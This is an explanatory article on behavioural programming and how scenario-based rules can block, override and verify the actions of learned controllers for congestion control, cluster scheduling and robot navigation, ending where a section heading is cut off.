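# Behavioural programming for constraining and verifying learned controllers in networks and robots

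## What is a learned controller, and why add hand-written rules to it?

Behavioural programming is a way of building software that reacts to events. The programmer writes many small, independent programs called scenarios, each describing one thing the system should do or must not do, and an engine runs them together. Since 2020 researchers, many of them at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Weizmann Institute of Science, have combined scenarios with learned controllers, neural networks that repeatedly read measurements and choose a system's next action. They have used scenarios to override a network's choices, shape its training, and state the properties it should have. Most of this work concerns setting the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, scheduling jobs on a shared cluster of machines, and steering a small robot to a target.

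### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers. Numbers enter at an input layer, pass through one or more hidden layers, and leave at an output layer. Each unit in a hidden layer, called a neuron, multiplies the values it receives by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

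*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) works through a network small enough to evaluate by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. When both inputs are 1, the first hidden neuron computes 1·1 + 2·1 + 1 = 4, and ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, leaves the 4 unchanged. The second computes −5·1 + 1·1 + 2 = −2, which ReLU changes to 0, so it contributes nothing to the next layer. In that layer, one neuron computes −2·4 + 1 = −7, which also becomes 0, and the other computes 3·4 − 3 = 9. The output neuron multiplies the 9 by −2, so the network outputs −18.

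A controller often has one output neuron per action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) uses a toy controller of this kind with two inputs and two actions. The inputs (1, 0) produce the scores 1 and 0, so the system takes the first action. The inputs (0, 1) produce 0 and 3, so it takes the second. People call these networks opaque because someone can check every step of the calculation and still not know why the weights have the values they have.

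The weights come from training. In reinforcement learning an agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action*, and then receives a number, the *reward*, along with the next state. A *policy* is the mapping from states to actions (or to probabilities of actions). Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away keeps about a third of its value. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning means that a neural network represents the policy.

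How does a stream of rewards turn into weights? Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple method. They let the current policy run through the same sequence of events twenty times, with some randomness in its actions, and record the total reward that followed each action. They then change the weights θ by

θ ← θ + α Σₜ ∇ log π(sₜ, aₜ) (vₜ − bₜ).

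Here π(sₜ, aₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took, vₜ is the return that followed, bₜ is the average return at the same step over the twenty runs, and α is a step size. The update makes actions that did better than average more likely and the rest less likely. Later systems mostly use a refinement called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

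The designer's wishes enter this process only through the reward. If the reward leaves something out, training has no particular reason to produce it.

### Congestion control: Custard and Aurora

Congestion control chooses how fast each sender transmits. Many senders share each Internet link, and none knows how many others there are or how much the link can carry. Sending too fast fills the buffers along the path, which delays packets and eventually causes losses, while sending too slowly wastes capacity.

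Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, built a learned controller for this task and called it Aurora. It divides time into consecutive *monitor intervals* and holds the sending rate fixed within each one. From the acknowledgements that come back, it computes three statistics for the interval:

- the latency gradient, meaning how fast delay is rising or falling;
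- the latency ratio, which is the interval's mean delay divided by the lowest mean delay of any interval so far;
- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged.

These are relative measures, chosen so that a policy learned on one link has a chance of working on another. The network reads them for the last few intervals and outputs a single number a. If a is zero or positive, the new rate is the old one multiplied by (1 + 0.025a); if a is negative, it is the old one divided by (1 − 0.025a). An output of 2 therefore raises a rate of 200 packets per second to 210, and an output of −2 lowers it to about 190. The reward is

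10 · throughput − 1000 · latency − 2000 · loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds, and loss as a fraction of packets sent. Ten more packets per second are worth as much as a tenth of a second less delay, or five percentage points less loss. The network itself is tiny: two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons.

Custard is Aurora's earlier form. The same five researchers describe it in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and it uses the same framework of monitor intervals and rate changes. But its network differs from Aurora's. It has three hidden layers of 32 neurons and reads six statistics per interval, including the raw sending rate and the reward, whereas Aurora reads three, all ratios or gradients. Some later work on rules and verification uses Custard and some uses Aurora, and a result about Custard does not automatically apply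 to Aurora.

One reason to want a learned controller is that it can respond differently to random losses and congestion. On a link that drops 1% of packets at random, TCP CUBIC, the standard protocol in Linux, cuts its rate at every loss and leaves much of the link idle. Aurora, a learned controller built by Jay and colleagues, often raises its rate after random losses and holds back when the losses come from congestion. It was trained on simulated links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second but also filled links of up to 128 megabits per second.

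Learned controllers also failed under conditions nobody would have thought to check. Aurora did badly on links with a delay of 1 millisecond because the test environment added about a millisecond of noise that the training simulator lacked. Custard's throughput collapsed on links with a base delay between 40 and 80 milliseconds, even though that range includes one of the two delays it had trained on. Jay and colleagues traced this to 2 or 3 milliseconds of noise, which led the controller to cut its rate. In the simulator, without the noise, the same test ran near capacity. More recently, *Canopy* (2024) reports that established neural congestion controllers are not robust to measurement noise and can make a connection perform very poorly.

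### Job scheduling: DeepRM

DeepRM, which Mao and colleagues trained by the method above, decides which waiting jobs to start on a cluster with limited processor time and memory. Its state is a set of images, some showing how much of each resource the running jobs will occupy over the coming time steps and others showing what each waiting job needs. In the experiments, it had ten slots for waiting jobs and a counter for the backlog behind them. Its actions are to schedule the job in any one slot or to start nothing, which is called the "void" action.

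Several jobs may start at the same moment, so the designers freeze the clock while the network picks jobs one at a time. The clock advances when the network picks void or makes an invalid choice.

The reward at each time step is minus the sum of 1/T over all jobs in the system, where T is a job's duration. A job that needs two time steps and spends six in the system lowers the total reward by 6 · ½ = 3. This is the job's *slowdown*, the time from arrival to completion divided by the time the job needs. So a policy that maximises reward also minimises average slowdown. In one simulated comparison, DeepRM, which has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, reached an average slowdown of 2.81, against 4.59 for the best hand-written scheduler.

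### Navigation without a map: the Turtlebot3

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, trained a network to drive the Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map and without hitting anything. The network's nine inputs are seven distance readings from a lidar, which is a laser range sensor, and the distance and direction of the target. It has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs, for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The team trained the controller in a simulator and then moved it to the real robot.

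The reward adds 1 for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for a collision. At every other step it is three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001. Agents trained on this reward reached the target without a collision in about 95% of runs, but some of the successful ones still behaved foolishly. They turned left and right on the spot, made a long series of right turns where a few left turns would have done, and sometimes failed to drive towards an unobstructed target straight ahead. One reason may be that a wasted turn leaves the distance unchanged and lowers the reward by only 0.001. Ten wasted turns reduce the total by a hundredth of the reward for reaching the target, plus a little more from discounting.

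### In what sense these systems are cyber-physical

Of the four controllers, only the Turtlebot3 controller drives a physical machine. Custard and Aurora are software that runs at the sending end of a network connection. DeepRM, also software, assigns jobs to a computer cluster, and its designers tested it in simulation.

In the strict sense, a cyber-physical system couples software to a physical process that the software both measures and changes. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool, uses "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems" for closed control loops that contain a neural network, and one of its case studies is adaptive cruise control in a car. The robot fits this definition. The other three fit only in a looser sense, because they have the same loop, in which each output alters the next measurements, but they control a queue of packets or jobs instead of a moving body.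 Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*. They note that both kinds of system evaluate the network repeatedly, but that work on mixed digital and physical systems concentrates on continuous dynamics. For hand-written rules, the loop is what matters, because a rule has to handle the effects of its own last intervention.

### Safety and liveness

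Computer scientists sort most requirements that a rule might guarantee into two classes. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. The congestion examples below come from Eliyahu and colleagues, and the scheduling examples come from Kazak and colleagues. The robot examples restate what Corsi's team counted as success.

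| Task | Safety property | Liveness property |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion control | When packet loss is very high, the sender always lowers its rate | If network conditions stay excellent, the sender eventually raises its rate |
| Job scheduling | The scheduler never starts a job when no resources are free | Every job eventually gets its turn |
| Robot navigation | The robot never hits an obstacle | The robot eventually reaches its target |

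A finite record of a run can show that a safety property was violated, for example by including the moment of a collision. A liveness property is harder to refute, because no finite record of a job waiting can show that it would have waited forever. One typically has to find a loop, a series of states that returns to its starting state without the good event happening. Setting a deadline for the good event ("within fifty steps") removes this difficulty, but then one has to choose the deadline.

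### The job that does not exist

DeepRM's actions refer to slots, and a slot may be empty. Nothing in the network's structure prevents an empty slot from getting the highest score, and Katz reports that the network does sometimes pick a job that is not in the queue. In their released code, DeepRM's designers added a check after the network's output that changes such a choice to "pass", the void action. In their paper, any invalid choice lets the clock advance, including the choice of a job that exists but does not fit into the free resources.

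The three-line check is a sensible fix because it removes the fault, whereas retraining would change weights that the network uses in every other situation too, and would not guarantee that the fault was gone. DeepRM contains other checks of this sort, as does Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. Faults can also remain after a system is released. Kazak and colleagues examined the released DeepRM network and found, for instance, that it does not always start one of five small waiting jobs when half of the resources are free.

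Katz objects to the form of these patches. They are unrestricted Python code in the module that calls the network and processes its output, and he expects them to cause three kinds of problems.

As the checks multiply, the code becomes convoluted and harder to understand or extend. When two checks apply at once, the code may also leave unclear which should take precedence, or whether one may react to the other's result. Suppose someone repairs the fault that Kazak's team found by adding a second check to DeepRM. If the choice is "pass" while small jobs wait and resources are free, the new check starts the first job in the queue. Both checks are correct, but if the network picks an empty slot in that situation, the result depends on which check runs first. If the empty-slot check runs first, it produces a "pass", the new check catches it, and a job starts. If the new check runs first, it does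 nothing because there is no "pass" yet. The empty-slot check then produces one, and the cluster idles.

Katz also worries that such conditions will grow more elaborate and hide part of the system's logic where other developers would not expect it. Hidden logic is also a problem for anyone who analyses the network. Kazak's team ask readers to treat their negative findings with caution, partly because some of the systems have "sanity checks" that override the network. Someone therefore has to read the Python code to find out whether a fault in the network is also a fault in the product.

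Katz predicted these three troubles but did not count bugs in patched controllers or time programmers working on them. None of the three arises with a single check, such as the empty-slot check on its own. The prediction is more plausible because faults in learned controllers come to light one at a time, often after release, so patches tend to accumulate. Katz proposed keeping the rules but changing the language, writing each rule as a scenario in a behavioural program.

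## How does a behavioural program work?

Behavioural programming began with message sequence charts, which engineers have long used to show how the parts of a system interact. Vertical lines stand for the parts, and arrows for the messages between them. A chart shows one possible course of events and has no notation for what must happen or must never happen. Live sequence charts, which Werner Damm and David Harel introduced in 2001, added that notation, and later tools could execute a set of charts as a program. In 2010 Harel, Assaf Marron and Gera Weiss brought the idea to ordinary code with BPJ, a package for Java. *Behavioral Programming* (Harel, Marron and Weiss, 2012) then presented it as an approach that suits any programming language.

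The must, may and must-not of the charts became three declarations in code. A scenario can request an event, wait for it, or block it.

### The execution cycle

All the scenarios in a behavioural program, which many of the papers call *b-threads*, go through the same cycle:

1. Each scenario runs its own code until it reaches a synchronisation point. There it declares which events it requests, which it waits for and which it blocks, and pauses.
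2. Once every scenario has paused, the event selection mechanism collects the declarations. An event is *enabled* if at least one scenario requests it and none blocks it.
3. The mechanism picks one enabled event.
4. The scenarios that requested or waited for that event resume and run to their next synchronisation point. The others stay paused, and their declarations still count in the next round.

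If scenarios request events but other scenarios block all of them, the program is in deadlock. If no scenario requests anything, the program either has finished or is waiting for outside input.

Scenarios affect one another only through the events they request and block. An event is only a name, and code outside the program gives it an effect. *BPjs* (Bar-Sinai, Weiss and Shmuel, 2018) describes a bath controller in which the engine picks an event and the surrounding application opens the corresponding tap.

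### Hot and cold water

The standard teaching example is filling a bath with hot and cold water. One scenario requests the event HOT three times, each time adding a little hot water, and then ends. A second scenario does the same with COLD. Neither blocks anything, so the engine can pick either event until one of the scenarios has finished. The three HOTs and three COLDs can therefore occur in any order, which gives 6!/(3!·3!) = 20 possible runs.

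Suppose someone then notices a danger and asks that two hot pours never follow each other. A programmer could write conditions into the hot scenario. Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead leave both scenarios alone and add a third, called "control", which repeats two steps. It waits for HOT. Then it blocks HOT while it waits for any event at all. One run of the three scenarios goes like this:

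| Round | Requests | Blocks | Enabled | Engine picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HOT, COLD | none | HOT, COLD | HOT |
| 2 | HOT, COLD | HOT | COLD | COLD |
| 3 | HOT, COLD | none | HOT, COLD | HOT |
| 4 | HOT, COLD | HOT | COLD | COLD |
| 5 | HOT, COLD | none | HOT, COLD | COLD |
| 6 | HOT | none | HOT | HOT |

Of the 20 orders, four obey the new rule. With H for hot and C for cold, they are HCHCHC, HCHCCH, HCCHCH and CHCHCH.

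But the program can also get stuck, even though each scenario correctly encodes its own requirement. Suppose the engine picks COLD three times, which ends the cold scenario, and then picks HOT. The control scenario now blocks HOT until another event happens, but HOT is the only event still requested, so the program is in deadlock with two hot pours missing. The runs CCCH, HCCCH, CHCCH and CCHCH all end in deadlock, and an engine that picks among the enabled events with equal odds will produce one of them half the time.

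A stricter rule avoids this. The Interleave scenario in *Context-Oriented Behavioral Programming* (Elyasaf, 2020) blocks HOT until a COLD has occurred, then blocks COLD until a HOT has occurred, and so on. Only CHCHCH remains, and it always finishes. Interleave is meant to ensure that two pours of the same type never follow each other, but it also forbids HCHCHC, which meets that requirement.

The number of runs a rule removes depends on the rest of the program. *From Stories to Bugs* (Weiss, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2026) applies the no-two-in-a-row rule to three presses of a green button and ten of a red one, and the number of runs falls from 286 to 165. Only 11 further runs get stuck, because there are usually enough red presses to separate the green ones.

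### The formal definition

Katz defines a scenario over a set of events E as a tuple

O = ⟨Q, δ, q₀, R, B⟩

with these parts:

- Q is a set of states, one for each synchronisation point, and q₀ is the initial state.
- R(q) is the set of events the scenario requests in state q, and B(q) is the set it blocks there.
- δ(q, e) is the set of states to which the scenario may move when event e occurs in state q.

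Harel and Katz explain in *Scaling-Up Behavioral Programming* that the transitions specify which events a scenario waits for, so the tuple has no separate set for them. A scenario in state q waits for event e if δ has a transition for e from q. If δ has no such transition, the scenario stays in q when e occurs.

The control scenario has two states, here called *open* and *shut*. It starts in *open* and requests nothing in either state. B(open) is empty and B(shut) = {HOT}. HOT moves it from *open* to *shut*, and COLD moves it back.

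Several scenarios combine into one larger scenario. Its state is the list of their states (q₁, …, qₙ), and when an event occurs, each scenario moves according to its own δ. The set of enabled events is

(R₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Rₙ(qₙ)) − (B₁(q₁) ∪ … ∪ Bₙ(qₙ)),

the union of all requests minus the union of all blocks. A run starts from the initial states, picks an enabled event, moves, and repeats. In the bath program the hot and cold scenarios have four states each (three, two, one or no pours left) and the control scenario has two, so the combined scenario has at most 4 · 4 · 2 = 32 states.

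### Adding a rule without editing the others

Under this formula, one block outweighs any number of requests. Ten more scenarios requesting HOT would not change the union, which already contains it, but a single scenario that blocks HOT removes it from the result.

It also explains why a programmer can add the control scenario without changing the other two. A scenario that requests nothing can only add to the blocked events that the engine subtracts. At every synchronisation point, the new program therefore has the same choices as the old one or fewer. It can only produce sequences of events that the old program could also have produced, so it cannot do anything harmful that the old one could not. It can still lose liveness, because each new block may remove a needed event, as happened in the bath example.

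The enabled set also doesn't depend on which scenario the engine queries first, because a union is the same in any order. By contrast, with two Python checks on DeepRM, the outcome could depend on which ran first. Two rules can still conflict, but if together they block every event, the program deadlocks, which is easier to notice than a check that silently has no effect.

Elyasaf, Yaacov and Weiss (2022), in *What Petri Nets Oblige Us to Say*, call a change of this kind "purely additive". Their main example is a railway crossing with four scenarios, one per requirement:

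- The first requests that a train approach, enter and leave, in that order, over and over.
- The second waits for an approaching train, then requests that the barriers go down, and then requests that they go up again.
- The third blocks the train from entering until the barriers are down.
- The fourth blocks the barriers from rising between a train's approach and its departure.

The second scenario requests that the barriers rise as soon as they are down, which would be dangerous on its own. It contains no condition about trains because the fourth scenario blocks the barriers from rising until the train has gone.

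Not every change is additive. Suppose the bath needs a fourth hot pour, and someone adds a scenario that requests HOT once. The total stays at three, because the first HOT satisfies both the new scenario's request and the old scenario's first request. The new scenario would have to wait for three HOTs before making its request, so the programmer must know what the old scenario does. To cut the total to two, the programmer could add a scenario that blocks HOT after the second pour, but the old scenario would then keep requesting a third forever, so in this case it is better to edit the old scenario.

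Ashrov, Yaacov and Katz (2026), in *From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code*, tested adding scenarios to a larger program, a two-player version of the card game Taki. One scenario per player requests every card in that player's hand, legal or not, and rule scenarios block the illegal plays. The team then asked a large language model to write a playing strategy as further scenarios, without changing the existing ones. The strategy won 64.9% of its games against a player that chose legal moves at random. The simulations ran 10,000 games per pairing and showed no deadlocks or runtime errors.

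The strategy scenarios in that game depend on the existing program, however. For example, after certain cards, the team's hand-written ones must wait for an event called DonePostAction, which other scenarios request when a move is complete. Someone can add a scenario without editing the old code, but still has to know its events and what they mean.

### Which enabled event does the engine pick?

The formal definition doesn't specify how an engine chooses among the allowed events. Some engines pick at random, and some look ahead to avoid choices that lead to deadlock. BPJ gives each scenario a fixed priority, so its bath program with only two scenarios always pours hot water three times and then cold water three times. Adding a third scenario that forces the two to alternate changes the order to hot, cold, hot, cold, hot, cold. An added block is therefore guaranteed not to add runs to the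 set the scenarios allow, but it can make a priority scheme select a run that it never selected before.

A request's priority never overrides a block. The engine that Ashrov's team used attaches a number to each request, removes the events that any scenario blocks, and then picks the remaining request with the lowest number, choosing at random if several tie. In one of their hand-written strategies, a card that lets a player discard several others has priority 4, its wild version has 6, and every other card has 10. The player therefore prefers the first card but still cannot play it when the rules forbid it.

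A low-priority request can also keep a program from getting stuck. Harel and Katz describe a door lock in which one scenario requests that the door open for whoever has scanned a card, while another blocks the event for people on a blacklist. If the first scenario requested only the opening, the lock would hang at the first blacklisted visitor. So it also requests an event called "idle", which the engine picks only when the opening is blocked.

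The same method would fix the bath example: a fourth scenario could request a PAUSE at the lowest priority. After CCCH, the engine would pick PAUSE, which counts as "any event" for the control scenario, and HOT would become available again. This may be enough if the rule is meant to prevent a surge of hot water, but not if it is meant to control the temperature of the bath.

### Events that carry numbers

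Each of DeepRM's eleven actions and the Turtlebot3's three moves can be a named event. Aurora outputs a real number, and no finite list of names covers every value. *On-the-Fly Construction of Composite Events in Scenario-Based Modeling Using Constraint Solvers* (Katz, Marron and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same difficulty with a drone that can turn and climb at the same time, each at any speed within its limits.

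Their answer is to make the event a set of values for some variables. Scenarios request and block conditions on these variables. The engine passes the conditions to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all of them or reports that none exist. If the scenarios request φ₁, …, φₘ and block β₁, …, βₖ, the solver looks for values that satisfy

(φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₘ) ∧ ¬β₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬βₖ.

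In words, at least one request holds and no block does, which is the ordinary selection rule written in logic. Katz gives a small example with an integer e. One scenario requests e ≥ 5 and another blocks e ≥ 7, so the solver may return 5 or 6. If a third scenario blocked every value below 7, no value would remain and the program would deadlock.

With conditions like these, one scenario can narrow a choice that another leaves open. Katz and colleagues had a simulated rover follow another rover, steering the follower by setting the power of its left and right wheels. When the leader is off to the right, one scenario requires only that the left wheels get more power than the right. Another allows unequal powers only if one side gets 40 and the other 0. The solver combines these conditions and returns 40 for the left and 0 for the right.

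The solver has to satisfy only one request, even when scenarios make several. If one scenario requests x₁ > 50 and another requests x₂ > 50, the solver may return x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 51, although no scenario requested a small x₁. Katz and colleagues point out this problem and suggest either solving for each variable separately or using a solver that satisfies as many requests as it can.

For the drone, they change the rule and require every condition to hold. Let v be the vertical speed, between −5 and 5, and h the horizontal speed, between −10 and 10. The navigation scenario requires a right turn, h ≥ 6. A sensor has detected an electrical wire ahead, so another scenario requires a left turn or a climb, h ≤ −3 or v ≥ 2. The values h = 8 and v = 3 satisfy both conditions, and the drone turns right while climbing. If the two conditions were ordinary requests, h = 8 and v = 0 would also be allowed,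 and the drone would not avoid the wire. Under the ordinary rule, a programmer who needs a condition to hold must therefore block its opposite rather than just request it.

### What does a solver cost?

Calling a solver at every step takes time, but so does checking a long list of named events. Yaacov and colleagues measured runtime and memory for both methods on three problems:

- **Buckets.** One player pours a fixed amount of water into a ring of buckets and the other empties a few neighbouring ones, while a blocking scenario keeps every bucket within its capacity. The discrete version needs a separate event for each possible state of the buckets.
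- **Bit-flip.** Each move reverses a row or a column of a grid of zeros and ones, and at each move one row or column is off limits.
- **Polygon.** The program has to find a point that lies inside a circle but outside a regular polygon drawn within it. The discrete version tries the points of a grid and makes the grid finer when it finds none.

The solver version clearly outperformed the discrete version on the first two problems. The discrete version's runtime and memory use grew exponentially with the capacity of the buckets and the size of the bit-flip grid. The solver version's runtime and memory use stayed constant on the bucket problem and grew exponentially on bit-flip, but much more slowly than the discrete version's.

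On the polygon, the two versions were closer in runtime, which rose steeply for both. The discrete version was at least as fast as the solver until the polygon had 164 edges, when its runtime rose sharply. As the number of edges grows, the polygon fills more of the circle. At 164 edges, the widest gap between them is less than 0.0002 for a circle of radius 1, so a grid needs very small steps to be sure of having a point in the gap. Yaacov's team add that some polygons were easy for the discrete version and others needed a much finer grid. The solver used less memory throughout, and its memory use levelled off at about 100 edges.

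They conclude that the solver is superior. That is fair for problems where the number of possible events grows very quickly, but three puzzles provide little evidence about a controller that has to answer within a fixed time at every step. The robot has three moves, so a list of names is enough.

### Tools

Most controllers, unlike the bath program, need to keep track of time. Harel and Katz built a web server out of scenarios, including its implementation of TCP, the protocol that delivers Internet data reliably and in order. TCP has to resend data if no acknowledgement arrives in time. A scenario that slept until the deadline would freeze the whole program, because the engine waits for every scenario to reach its synchronisation point. Their C++ framework, BPC, therefore lets a scenario attach a timeout to its declarations. For example, one scenario can block a railway gate from rising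 for 30 seconds after it comes down while the rest of the program keeps running.

BPC has other features that the server needed. Scenarios can create new scenarios while the program runs, for example one for each message still waiting for an acknowledgement. Events can carry data such as a network address. Programmers can supply their own function for choosing among enabled events, which can use the run's history. BPC can also split the selection mechanism across several machines.

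BPjs embeds a behavioural program in a larger application. Programmers write the scenarios in JavaScript, and a Java application runs them. The application puts outside events, such as a warning that the bath is about to overflow, into a queue, and the engine notifies the application of every event it picks. Scenarios can also contain assertions, which are conditions that should always be true. When an assertion fails, the program stops, and the application can restart it or switch to a safe mode. Before anyone runs the program, BPjs can search its states for failed assertions and deadlocks.

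In ScenarioTools, engineers can also write down what they assume about the environment. *SCENARIOTOOLS* (Greenyer, Gritzner and colleagues, 2017) presents it as a suite for systems whose structure changes as they run, such as cars that communicate while they move. *A Scenario-based MDE Process for Developing Reactive Systems* (Greenyer, Gritzner and colleagues) uses the suite's own scenario language to specify a cleaning robot. *Guarantee scenarios* define what the robot's software must do, such as eventually cleaning a dirty room. *Assumption scenarios* describe how engineers assume the environment behaves, for instance that a robot which sets off for an adjacent room eventually arrives.

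The tool then treats the specification as a game between the software and its environment, and checks whether the software can satisfy the guarantees whatever the environment does within the assumptions. Even if it can, some of its allowed moves may be bad. For example, the robot could go back and forth forever between two rooms while a third stays dirty. Engineers add scenarios until every allowed move is safe, and ScenarioTools translates the result into Java. Greenyer's team ran the code on a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi.

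Context-oriented behavioural programming handles rules that apply only in some circumstances, or to many similar things. A building may have dozens of rooms with taps, each needing its own hot, cold and control scenarios. Elyasaf's extension, implemented in JavaScript, lets the programmer tie a scenario to a query on a store of data, such as "all rooms with taps". The engine starts a separate copy of the scenario for every result, including rooms that appear later, and events can update the data. Without such an extension, programmers tend to share data through global variables. Elyasaf objects that this breaks the rule that scenarios interact only through events, so the program can no longer be formally verified.

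BPpy runs scenarios in Python, the language of most machine-learning software. Yaacov (2023), in *BPpy*, designed it to work with other Python tools, so that scenarios can support AI-driven systems and vice versa. Each scenario is a Python *generator*, a function that can pause, return a value and later continue from the same place, as a synchronisation point requires. BPpy's documentation covers solver-based events, priorities, external events, several kinds of model checking, and an interface for training a reinforcement-learning agent on a behavioural program.

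## How can scenarios override a trained network?

A trained network declares no events, so the other scenarios in a behavioural program cannot block its actions. Katz therefore adds a scenario that represents the network by requesting its possible actions as events. Other scenarios can then block some of these events, just as the control scenario in the bath program blocks hot water.

### What an override rule is

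Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩. P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q is a condition on its outputs, and α is an action. If P and Q both hold when the system evaluates the network, the system takes α, even if the network's output selects a different action.

His example uses the toy controller with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two actions, y₁ and y₂:

⟨x₁ > 0 ∧ x₂ < x₁, true, y₂⟩

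At the inputs (1, 0), the network alone would select y₁. P holds because 1 is greater than 0 and 0 is less than 1. Q is "true", which always holds, so the rule changes the action to y₂. If Q were "y₂ > 10" instead, the rule would not change the action here, because the score of y₂ is 0.

DeepRM's check for empty slots fits the same form, with one triple per slot. P is "slot i is empty", Q is "slot i has the highest score", and α is "pass".

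However, the triple doesn't resolve one of Katz's complaints about Python patches. If someone adds a second rule, ⟨x₁ > 0, true, y₁⟩, both rules apply at (1, 0). One requires y₂ and the other y₁, and the definition doesn't specify which takes precedence, so the behavioural program has to specify how rules combine.

### The network as a scenario

The stand-in is called O_DNN (DNN is short for deep neural network). The program has one input event for each possible input to the network and one output event for each action the network can choose. O_DNN repeatedly waits for an input event, then requests all the output events at once while blocking every other event. The blocking prevents the engine from picking an unrelated event between the input and the network's output.

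The network is therefore a black box to the other scenarios. After an input, one of the outputs will follow, but O_DNN does not determine which. When the program runs, the engine evaluates the real network on the real input and triggers the highest-scoring output that no scenario is blocking. If scenarios block all the outputs, the program deadlocks and stops.

Katz adds three conventions:

- A single scenario, called the sensor, requests input events. It does so whenever the system needs a decision.
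- Other scenarios may wait for input events but may not block them.
- Only O_DNN may request output events. Other scenarios may wait for them or block them.

He explains that the arrangement lets scenarios monitor the network by waiting and interfere with it by blocking. Without the restrictions, a scenario could block an input event, and the system would make no decision about the measurement that had arrived. Any scenario could also request an output, and the engine might trigger it while O_DNN was still waiting for an input, so the system would act without having evaluated the network.

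The conventions also mean that an override scenario can only remove options. It forces an action by blocking all the others, and forbids an action by blocking that one and letting the network choose among the rest. It cannot introduce an action the network has no output for. The Turtlebot3's network, for example, has no output for stopping or reversing, so no override scenario could make the robot do either.

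Using one event per input works only if the set of possible inputs is finite, but even the toy network accepts any pair of real numbers. Katz therefore uses the composite events described in the previous section. A single event signals that the inputs have received values, and a scenario waiting for that event can read the values and use them to determine its next step.

### The example rule at work

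As a scenario, the example rule has two states. In the first it waits for the input event. If the values satisfy x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, it moves to the second state, where it blocks y₁ until y₂ occurs, and then it returns. If they don't, it stays where it is. Two decisions in a row look like this:

| Round | Requests | Blocked by the rule | Enabled | Engine picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor: input (1, 0) | none | input (1, 0) | input (1, 0) |
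| 2 | O_DNN: y₁, y₂ | y₁ | y₂ | y₂ |
| 3 | Sensor: input (0, 1) | none | input (0, 1) | input (0, 1) |
| 4 | O_DNN: y₁, y₂ | none | y₁, y₂ | y₂ |

The system takes y₂ in both rounds. In round 2, the network selects y₁, but the rule blocks it. In round 4, the rule is inactive, and the network selects y₂ itself.

This scenario has no counterpart to Q, which matters in general but not here, because Q was "true". All scenarios declare their blocks before the engine picks an output, so a block can't depend on what the network chose. Many rules can still be enforced. For example, blocking y₁ in advance has the same effect as "if the network picks y₁, stop it", because blocking an action the network would not have taken changes nothing.

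Some override rules cannot be expressed by blocking alone. A scenario cannot make its block depend on a score such as y₂ > 10, because it receives the outputs only after the decision. With three or more actions, it also cannot replace y₁ with y₃ while leaving y₂ alone. If it blocks only y₁, the engine may select y₂ instead. If it blocks both, it also overrides the network when y₂ was the first choice. *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (2023) removes this limit with modifier scenarios, which can react to the network's decision within the same time step.

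Scenarios make up for this by having memory. A triple concerns only one evaluation of the network, but a scenario can keep a count or compare the current decision with earlier ones.

### The DeepRM rule

Katz used BPC, the C++ framework, to write override scenarios for two real controllers. The DeepRM scenario, EnsureJobExists, assumes a queue of five slots, half the number in DeepRM's own experiments, and six outputs: y₀ for "pass" and y₁ to y₅ for starting the job in the corresponding slot. For each input, the scenario checks which slots hold a job and blocks the outputs for the empty ones. Once the engine has picked an output, the scenario waits for the next input.

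The scenario never blocks y₀, so on its own it can never cause a deadlock. Even with an empty queue, "pass" remains.

EnsureJobExists behaves slightly differently from the Python check it replaces. Suppose there are jobs in slots 1 and 4, and the network's highest scores are 0.5 for slot 3, 0.3 for slot 4 and 0.15 for "pass". The Python check finds that slot 3 is empty and changes the choice to "pass", so the clock advances and no job starts. EnsureJobExists blocks y₂, y₃ and y₅, so the engine selects y₄, which has the highest remaining score, and the job in slot 4 starts if there is room for it. To reproduce the original check, the scenario would need a condition on the network's output, forcing "pass" only when the network's top choice is an empty slot.

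Starting a job may not be better than wasting a time step, for instance if the job in slot 4 is long and would hold up several short ones about to arrive.

The rule also leaves DeepRM's other faults in place. Kazak and colleagues found inputs for which the released network selects a job to start although the processors and memory are full, both with five small jobs waiting and with five large ones. Every slot holds a job in those cases, so EnsureJobExists blocks nothing. A second scenario could block y₁ to y₅ whenever the cluster is full. Both scenarios leave "pass" open, so together they still cannot deadlock.

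A third scenario could deal with the fault that makes the cluster idle while small jobs wait and half of the resources are free. It would block "pass" in that situation. Here two Python checks could give different results depending on their order, but the blocks of two scenarios simply add up. EnsureJobExists blocks the empty slots, the new scenario blocks "pass", and the network has to choose among the jobs that exist. (It might still choose one too big for the free resources, unless another scenario blocks those.)

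But the guarantee against deadlock no longer holds, because it required that no scenario block y₀. If the third scenario did not check that a job was waiting, an empty queue would leave all six outputs blocked. Model checking can find such conflicts before the system runs.

### Making something happen by blocking

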